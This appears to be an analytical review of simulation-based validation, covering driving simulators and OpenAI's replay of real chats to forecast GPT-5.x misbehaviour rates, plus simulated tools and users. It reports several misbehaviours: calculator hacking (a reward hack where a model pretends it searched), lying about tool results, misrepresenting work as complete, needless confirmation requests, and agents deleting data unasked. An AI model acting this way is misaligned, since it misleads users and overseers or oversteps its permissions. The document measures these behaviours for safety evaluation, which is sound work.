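A developer can test whether a simulator predicts real driving by driving a route with the current software and then simulating the same route with the same software. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and two universities, uses such pairs to correct a simulator's results.

Suppose a car averages 0.30 hard brakes per trip over 100 real trips, and simulations of the same trips average 0.50, so the simulator overestimates hard braking. Another 10,000 simulated trips average 0.60, which suggests that the 100 real trips were easier than usual. The simplest correction adds the 0.10 difference between the two simulated averages to the real average, giving an estimate of 0.40. The full method scales this correction by how strongly the real and simulated results correlate across trips.

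The benefit depends on that correlation, ρ (rho). With unlimited simulated trips, a given precision requires only 1 − ρ² times as many real trips as it would without simulation.

| Correlation between simulated and real results | Real trips needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

A correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real results would reduce the road testing needed by only a quarter. Luo and colleagues report more precise estimates in all three of their experiments, one of which paired simulated drives with real ones. They also train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene. This can raise the correlation, but the training uses up some of the pairs of simulated and real results. The method estimates averages, and they stress that rare, severe failures need separate tests.

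*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also checked its measures on real roads, both in targeted tests and in ordinary driving. Its approach weights errors by how uncertain the driving model was. Of the measures tried on the road, this weighted error tracked the car's success rate best and its overall driving score second best. This is encouraging because the same approach had done best in simulation.

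Some studies compare simulation with a road test that is itself partly simulated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of studies comparing simulation with reality, records which parts of each comparison were real and which were simulated, and it allows for studies with no explicit evaluation. For example, a track test in which a real car's software reacts to simulated pedestrians can validate a simulator's model of braking but not its model of pedestrians.

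### What retraining undoes

When the engineer changes the IDM's headway from 1.6 seconds to 1.2, the equation keeps its form, so she can work out from it which checks to repeat. Headway doesn't affect how a car accelerates on an empty road, so her earlier checks of that still hold. She does have to repeat her checks on jams, because Treiber and colleagues found that shorter headways make traffic less stable.

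Retraining a network can change any part of its behaviour, and nobody can tell from the new weights which parts have changed. Schofield and colleagues retrained TrafficBots with a random tenth of the cars following their recordings. Its realism score barely moved, from 0.662 to 0.655, while the share of scenes that confused it fell from 16.7% to 7.2%. Someone who checked only the realism score would have missed this improvement, and could miss a deterioration in the same way.

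Even a retrained copy of an existing design can differ noticeably from the original. Ahmadi and colleagues retrained a small version of SMART as a starting point for their own model. The retrained version scored 0.7824 in the Waymo challenge, compared with 0.7755 for the original entry. That difference is more than ten times the gap between first and second place in their table.

If a developer froze her simulated drivers or users once they had passed their tests, the simulation would gradually become less accurate as real people's habits changed. If she retrains them on fresh data, as a digital twin would need, she has to rerun every test, even those she expects to come out the same. The AI system under test also keeps changing. Misbehaviour rates differed between OpenAI's GPT-5 releases, so a replica that forecast one release well still needs checking on the next.

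## Can replaying real conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

A simulated user can fail in most of the ways a simulated driver can. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids these failures by keeping real users' messages and generating only the model's next reply. Williams and colleagues tried it on releases in the GPT-5 series and published their forecasts alongside the rates of misbehavior they measured after release.

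### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The new model is called the candidate model, and forecasting its behaviour takes five steps.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. For each one they keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
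2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply to each prefix, in a set-up meant to resemble the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading procedure for each kind, and measures how often it occurs. The misbehaviour rate is the share of replies that the procedure labels as a given kind, usually per 100,000. It serves directly as the forecast, and it can inform the decision to release.
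5. If OpenAI releases the model, the team runs the same procedure on real conversations with it and compares the rates.

For example, a user who has been planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 might ask how much seven nights at 118 euros cost. The team deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has GPT-5.4 write its own. GPT-5.4 might use its web browser tool as a calculator, then reply as though it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking". It features in both their most encouraging result and their biggest failure.

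The simulation stops after one reply, so it is an open-loop test. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the team's estimates.

This replica is a snapshot, unlike the Geneva motorway twin. The conversations used for the GPT-5.4 forecast ran from 11 December to 31 January, so even the newest were about five weeks old when the model came out in early March. The replica also keeps no state between conversations, so it can't show an agent's behavior drifting as it accumulates notes.

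### Which conversations, and which faults

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

The team used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, outside software that calls the models directly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The forecasts therefore cover only ordinary text chats, and don't cover faults that appear mainly when a company connects the model to its own systems.

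The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or making up what a tool returned. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading, and for the second group it could also read GPT-5.4's chain of thought. This matters for a category like "fabricated facts", where a model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

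Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two that take less work to produce. The first comes from OpenAI's existing test of new models on difficult prompts, which are real conversations that made earlier models misbehave. This test covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves as often as GPT-5.2 did.

### Better or worse than the last model?

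To forecast whether a problem will grow, the team compares a simulation of the old model with one of the new. In the GPT-5.4 study, for example, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase, because a bias that affects both simulations partly cancels out in the comparison.

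Across three releases and nine categories, there are 27 cases in which the difficult prompts offer a comparison.

| Cases | Number | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The top row shows the study's main result, 92% against 54%. Restricting it to larger changes is reasonable, since a developer has little reason to care whether a rate goes from 11.3 to 11.4. On small changes like that, neither method did much better than chance.

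The gap in the top row is less solid than it looks, because the two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five, but three of those were for one category, extremism, in successive releases. No model produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts, so that test showed a tie each time, which the team counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

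The cases also aren't independent. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that all nine kinds of disallowed content would become less common, and the difficult prompts predicted the same for every kind except extremism. Three of the nine became more common, and both methods got all three wrong. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the team made its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The rest are retrospective, which leaves more room for choices that happen to make the method look better.

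The simulation's one clear advantage over the difficult prompts is that it can make a forecast for any category that has a grader, while the prompts have to be collected anew for each category. Across all the tracked categories, it predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

Some accounts report the result less precisely than the paper does. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their GPT-5.4 study, although the figure pools three releases. The summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* omits the 1.5-fold condition, so a reader would think the method gets trends right 92% of the time, when the figure over all the comparable cases is 74%.

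### How far off were the rates?

The team measures forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 10 scores 2 whether the observed rate is 20 or 5. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, so the error was about 21-fold.

That was the largest error for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the three releases was 1.5-fold. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

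| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
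| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, which nobody could have done from GPT-5.2's record.

Anyone who relied on the forecast in the last row would have thought that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it was about to triple. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors, including this one, on differences between the simulation and the live service, which they think better engineering can reduce.

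A developer reading these forecasts before release would probably look for big departures from the old model's rates. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for an improvement but the problem got worse, which is more dangerous than the opposite error.

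### The registered tests

Researchers who can choose their analysis after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by registering their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Contrary to their main hypothesis, the simulation was not more accurate than assuming no change.

The registered score measures how surprising the real data would be to someone who believed the forecast. If the forecast rate is p, and k of n real replies are misbehaviour, then

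score = −[k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)] ÷ n

A lower score is better, and forecasting the true rate gives the best score on average. The team calculated the score for each category and averaged the differences between the two methods. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

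Three categories account for nearly all of the result. In units of one ten-thousandth, the simulation lost 10.0 on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking, and gained 9.7 on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together contributed about half a unit. Common misbehaviour dominates this score, so an error of a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts counted against the simulation more than an error of a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. The team acknowledges that it cares more about ratios, but chose this score because it suits statistical testing.

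So few categories drove the result that the test had little chance of detecting a modest advantage. The test failed to show that the simulation is better than "no change", but this is only weak evidence that the two are equally good. Still, "no change" is a weak baseline, and the team chose it for its main test.

The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform a decision about the release. The team then found and corrected two mistakes in the baseline figures.

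| Version | p-value against "no change" | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, baselines corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One mistake was a copying error that registered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made it seem that the "no change" forecast had missed a fourfold rise. Correcting this error alone turned the simulation's small average lead into a small deficit. The other mistake had made the estimates from the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, and the team deserves credit for publishing all three versions.

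The last figure in the table just meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Williams and colleagues advise against calling this result confirmatory, because they settled the final inputs after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts made before release passed neither test.

### Beating the difficult prompts

The team that built the test chose its prompts for their difficulty, so failure rates on them don't directly give the rates for ordinary use. To convert one rate to the other, Williams and colleagues plotted three earlier models' failure rates on the difficult prompts against the same models' rates in real use, with both on logarithmic scales. They did this for each of the nine categories, then fitted a straight line and used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate in real use.

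The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories. To get the p-value, the team considered all 512 ways of swapping the two methods' scores within the categories. If the methods were equally good, each way would be equally likely. Of the 512, 24 give the simulation at least as large an advantage as it had in the real result, so the p-value is 24 ÷ 512, or 0.047.

Forecasting from a line through three points is fragile. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 in real use. The observed rate was 11.4, and assuming no change would have predicted 13.3. Across these nine categories as a whole, assuming no change did nearly as well as the simulation. The simulation's lead over that assumption was about a twentieth of its lead over the difficult prompts, so the difficult prompts were a weak forecasting method here.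 They are still useful for checking how a model copes with hard cases, which is what OpenAI built them for.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 wasn't enough

Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs (20 categories in each of three releases). This is compatible with the failure to beat "no change" because the two results measure different things.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. In real use of GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 for stating in the chain of thought that it was in a test to 322 per 100,000 for fabricating facts. A forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which categories are common and which are rare, and can learn that from the previous model's rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation between the simulation's forecasts and the outcomes is 0.88,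 while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The Barcelona traffic model got its high R² in much the same way.

A forecast of no change is also hard to beat when rates change little. In nine of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's rate was within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's, and the simulation had a smaller error than the old rate in only three of them. It did better in eight of the other 11, where the rate had changed more. A developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change, so she can't simply use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest. She might do better by combining them, for example by starting from the old rate and moving part of the way towards the simulation's forecast, though the study doesn't test this.

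The simulation is therefore more useful the more the new model differs from the last one. If most releases resemble their predecessors, the old rates will usually be good enough, and the simulation is worth running for the occasional large change. It can catch changes such as a threefold rise in lying about tools, but its 21-fold error on calculator hacking is a good reason to check any dramatic forecast before acting on it.

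### A fault that arrived with GPT-5.1

Researchers need a grader to forecast how often a fault will occur, and they can't write one for a fault they haven't thought of. The audit in step three is meant to find such faults first. OpenAI knows of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over these releases, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that earned rewards in training but that its developers didn't want.

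Williams and colleagues took conversations with GPT-5, replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.1, and ran the automated audit. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. GPT-5 hadn't behaved this way in the original conversations, but the users' requests were enough to elicit the behavior from GPT-5.1.

This is probably the most useful thing the method has done, since neither simpler alternative could have done it. Assuming no change can't predict a new fault, and a collection of past failures contains only kinds of failure that have already occurred. But this is a single success, with a fairly common fault, in an audit the team ran when it already knew about the problem. The team calls the evidence limited. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations turned up nothing new, so that release didn't test whether the method could find a new fault.

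The same fault later produced the 21-fold error. The two results are compatible because an audit needs only a few clear examples to discover a fault, while forecasting its rate also requires the simulation to trigger it as often as real use does.

### A version for outsiders

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a replication or detailed critique of the study. An exact replication would need the company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried their method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

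The team took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The misbehavior rates predicted from these replies were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, it was right 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

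Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for the honesty-related categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

These are decent results for conversations two or three years old, written to much weaker models. They may also be more useful to an outsider than to OpenAI. An outside auditor doesn't normally know how often the previous model misbehaved in real use, so she can't use "no change" as a forecast.

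Some predictions were far off, which the averages don't show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within about 11-fold. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But for the six categories most closely tied to using tools and carrying out long tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport its work on a long task.

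Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply was misaligned, by its own understanding of the word. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two methods ranked those 11 models almost identically, even though the conversations were very different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly detect ordinary failings, such as poor handling of uncertainty, instead of the serious ones that Petri was built to find.

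They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. They repeated the comparison with a different judge and the ranking barely changed, but the second judge, o3, was also an OpenAI model. Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts what happens in use. To check that, the other companies would have to compare WildChat results with their own private records, as OpenAI did.

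### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. The company used the method more confidently in these cards over 2026, but gave little new evidence of the forecasts' accuracy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases in some estimates. Checking those estimates against GPT-5.5's real use would have been a second test on a new release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the simulation software had changed too much for a fair comparison. In April, OpenAI estimated that 56 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models in that category, so most of the drop must come from changes in how OpenAI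 measured it.

This problem will recur unless the company keeps an old version of the software running. Developers want to improve a simulation as soon as they see its errors, but each improvement makes earlier forecasts harder to check. The company could solve this with little effort by keeping only the version that made a forecast, unchanged, until the results are in.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5 but 40% more sexual content, a rate it still judged low enough for release. It also forecast a 30% fall in misrepresenting work as complete, and found no calculator hacking in the simulation. To decide which changes were real, OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With 20 categories, this could flag as many as two changes by chance, so the smaller changes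 are best treated as tentative.

OpenAI has also applied the method to its own staff's use of its coding agents, with simulated tools. In that simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company, which supports the method. However, the simulation was only partly a forecast, because some of the prefixes came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

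OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap is too large to be chance, and different tasks can't explain it because both models worked from the same prefixes. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for the public, who may use the model quite differently.

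## Where do a replica's errors come from?

A forecast made from old conversations can be wrong because people may bring different conversations to the new model. It can also be wrong because the new model may behave differently in the replica than in the live service, even when the conversation is the same. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors for GPT-5.4 by comparing three rates for each kind of misbehaviour.

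### Three rates

One rate is the forecast, which comes from GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. A second comes from running GPT-5.4 in the simulation on prefixes from its own conversations, which the team could do after the release. The third is how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real use.

The team finds the environment fidelity error by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own prefixes with its rate in real use. The model and the mix of conversations are the same in both, so apart from chance, any gap must come from the simulation's software and tools. The team finds the prefix fidelity error by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own prefixes with its simulated rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations. A prefix from the middle of a GPT-5.2 conversation includes GPT-5.2's earlier replies as well as the user's requests, and GPT-5.4 has to continue from those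 replies.

Here is an invented example.

| Replies from the new model | Misbehaviour per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Simulated, on the old model's prefixes (the forecast) | 20 |
| Simulated, on its own prefixes | 10 |
| In real use | 40 |

The environment cuts the forecast rate to a quarter of the true rate, and the old prefixes double it. Because these errors partly cancel, the forecast is off by only a factor of two, which makes the replica look more accurate than it is. Correcting only one of them could make the forecast worse. If the developer found prefixes more like the new model's own but left the environment alone, the forecast would fall from 20 towards 10, and the error would grow from twofold towards fourfold.

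For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with the actual 21-fold error for calculator hacking. OpenAI suspects that the main cause, which it has since fixed, was generating replies with different software from the live service. It expects environment errors to be easier to fix than those caused by differences between old and new conversations. A developer can also check the environment before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with its live record, but can't measure the error from differing conversations until the new model has users.

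However, the balance may have been different for GPT-5.2. The paper's appendix gives two simulated rates for that model's help with violent wrongdoing. The forecast for its release, made from GPT-5.1's conversations, was 6.2 per 100,000, while the real rate was 24.9. The team used the second simulated rate, 26.2, as the starting point for forecasting GPT-5.4, and it appears to come from GPT-5.2's own prefixes. If it does, using GPT-5.1's prefixes caused nearly all of the fourfold error in the forecast, unless the team changed the simulation software between the two runs.

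A release that brings new abilities could change people's conversations much more than these releases did. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would handle such a sudden change.

### Stale logs

Misbehaviour rates also change while the same model stays in service. The team tracked weekly rates for the models before GPT-5.4. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, though the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

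This suggests that recent conversations may give better forecasts than older ones. The team took GPT-5.2's prefixes from a window of more than seven weeks that included Christmas and New Year. A long window covers more kinds of conversation and is less sensitive to seasonal changes, but the team now thinks using only the latest traffic might have been better.

They caution that OpenAI changes the system prompt and other settings while a model is in service. Some of the weekly variation may therefore have nothing to do with users. In that case, fresher logs wouldn't help much, because the replica generates its replies anew and a developer could combine December's conversations with today's system prompt.

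Chat logs probably don't need to be as fresh as the minute-by-minute counts in the Geneva motorway twin, but an operator still needs a way to notice when a replica is out of date. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for mobile phone networks in which an AI controller tests changes on a digital twin. If the twin's readings differ from the network's by more than a set amount, the controller stops using the twin, relies on live measurements and makes smaller changes until the two agree again. In tests on a simulated network, removing the twin did moderate harm on average but more in rare conditions, such as a sudden crowd. A twin is also most likely to differ from the network when conditions change quickly, so the rule may switch it off when it would be most useful.

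### Simulated tools

The environment matters even more for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result affects what the agent does next. OpenAI has a second language model write those results to keep the untested model away from live systems.

This tool simulator is not very convincing without help, and the team gave it four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including passing faults such as a lost connection. These faults are worth keeping because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
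- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in a closed-off container, where it can actually run any command that doesn't need a network or other outside systems.
- **Past tool responses.** A searchable database of calls and results from other sessions shows what each tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look up what a network request would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

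Suppose an agent is repairing a program. When the agent runs the program's tests, the simulator can execute them in the container and return the real results. But if the agent tries to delete a shared folder on a live server, the simulator has to make up a confirmation and then respond for the rest of the session as if the folder were gone. If the old model never tried to delete anything, the original run contains no real response to a deletion that the simulator could copy.

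The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4 in Codex. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session with simulated tools. GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

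### Why fooling a judge isn't enough

The improvement is large, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator, so the judge may have missed the kinds of mistake the simulator tends to make. The team also tuned the two against each other over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge stricter. A judge from another company might have spotted more of the simulated sessions.

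A more basic problem is that a result can look real and still be wrong. If a simulator's output always looked ordinary but almost never included an error message, a judge would find nothing odd in any one session. But if agents cheat mostly when something has gone wrong, the replica would forecast far too little cheating.

Comparing outcomes is better. OpenAI did this by simulating GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, which measures the environment fidelity error directly. It reports that the simulated misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is the best evidence for the tool simulator, though for rare misbehaviour the error bars can be wide enough to hide a substantial difference.

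Researchers can also check simulated tools one call at a time. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used 50 recorded interactions with tools from Lark, a workplace app, half of which had failed. The team recreated the situation before each call, ran the call on a simulated tool, and compared the response with the recorded one. Their simulated tools scored about three times as high on text similarity as a baseline that returned generic error messages in place of the server's own. Including failed calls was a good choice, since a simulator that handles only successful ones would miss the situations where agents are most likely to misbehave.

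Unrealistic tools can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for a 2024 system that used a language model to simulate the tools, so some of the failures that system found were not real. But the paper also reports that safety tests in more realistic environments consistently find more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks. A developer with a crude replica therefore can't assume that its errors will overstate the danger.

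### Trying out repairs

Engineers can also use a replica to check an agent's actions just before it takes them. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system for repairing online services made up of many small programs that depend on each other. When something breaks, a language model proposes repairs of five types, such as restarting a program or undoing a settings change. The replica, which has a simple stand-in for each program, replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the proposed repair, and estimates how its effects would spread over the next minute.

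GuardedAct then calculates a confidence score for each repair:

confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the predicted disruption to the program and those connected to it, weighted by how much traffic each one handles. Bmax is the largest B among the proposed repairs. r is how easily that type of repair can be undone, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for rolling back a settings change. GuardedAct carries out repairs that score at least 0.6 and refers the others to a person.

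A restart passes only if its predicted disruption is no more than 44% of the worst candidate's, so an error in the replica can decide whether it passes. Undoing a settings change always scores at least 0.9, so GuardedAct goes ahead with it whatever the replica predicts.

The team caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network, 100 times each.

| Method | Service recovered | Healthy programs damaged | Referred to a person |
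|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Language model, five repair types only | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because limiting the model to five types of repair helped even without a replica. Trying out each repair in the replica added only about eight seconds and cut the damage by almost two-thirds. Some of that reduction may be due to people, since GuardedAct referred 35% of its repairs to them. Removing the replica cut the recovery rate by 10 to 12 percentage points for the two faults where it helped most, while removing the confidence score cut it by 14 to 20 points. The replica also can't correct a wrong diagnosis. If the model restarts the wrong program, the restart may look harmless in the replica and go ahead without fixing anything.

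*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses a twin to help a network recover from cyberattacks. The twin copies a small network with five servers. A language model suggests recovery commands, and the system runs them in the twin and rejects any that fail. In three attack scenarios with 50 runs each, the system recovered the network about 90% of the time, while general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so less than 75% of the time. Its recovery times were also 15.1% shorter on average, but they don't include the time spent planning and checking commands in the twin.

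The team ran all these tests inside the twin. A command that had already worked there was likely to work again, so the tests can't show how often it would fail on the original network. The GuardedAct trials are more informative because the repairs ran on a real cluster of computers, which the replica copied only roughly. If the replica wrongly predicted that a repair was safe, the damage could show up in the results.

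### Simulated users

OpenAI's chat simulation stops after one reply. A replica of a longer conversation needs simulated users, and language-model judges are a poor way to check whether those users are realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and real users 0.772. The simulated users' conversations tended to be longer, and the scoring rewarded follow-up questions. The paper doesn't conclude from these scores that the simulated users were more human.

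Comparing a whole set of simulated conversations with a set of real ones is more informative. For example, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures how much of the information needed for a task comes from the user. Suppose real users supply 40% of it and simulated users 60%. The odds that a given fact comes from the user are then 2.25 times as high in the simulation, so the agent gets less practice at asking for what it needs.

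*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences matter. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps customers with flights and shopping orders. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models did. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

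The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving all the details at once and complaining less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. But the agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. The team thinks this is because those models had trouble following the instructions for their role.

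The team combined six measures, covering customers' behaviour, the agent's success and customers' ratings, into an index out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. When the team told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behaviour became more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This experiment covered only 50 tasks, so better instructions might still work.

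Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The comparison with people used 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are fairly close only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Across difficulty levels, the simulated and real rates differed by an average of 15.1 points.

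On the hardest tasks, for example, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. The choice of tasks probably exaggerates this gap, because the team counted a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs. An agent with a one-in-five chance of success on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time, so the agent would probably have had some successes in another five runs with the same simulated customers.

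The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers could also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures in the first group but only 24.5% in the second. Real customers more often caused the failure themselves, for instance by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it.

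The participants in both studies were pursuing goals the researchers had given them, so they had little reason to lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied people deciding whether to spend their own money, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen reversed the roles in OpenAI's method, keeping the start of a real conversation and having a language model write the customer's next message. Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

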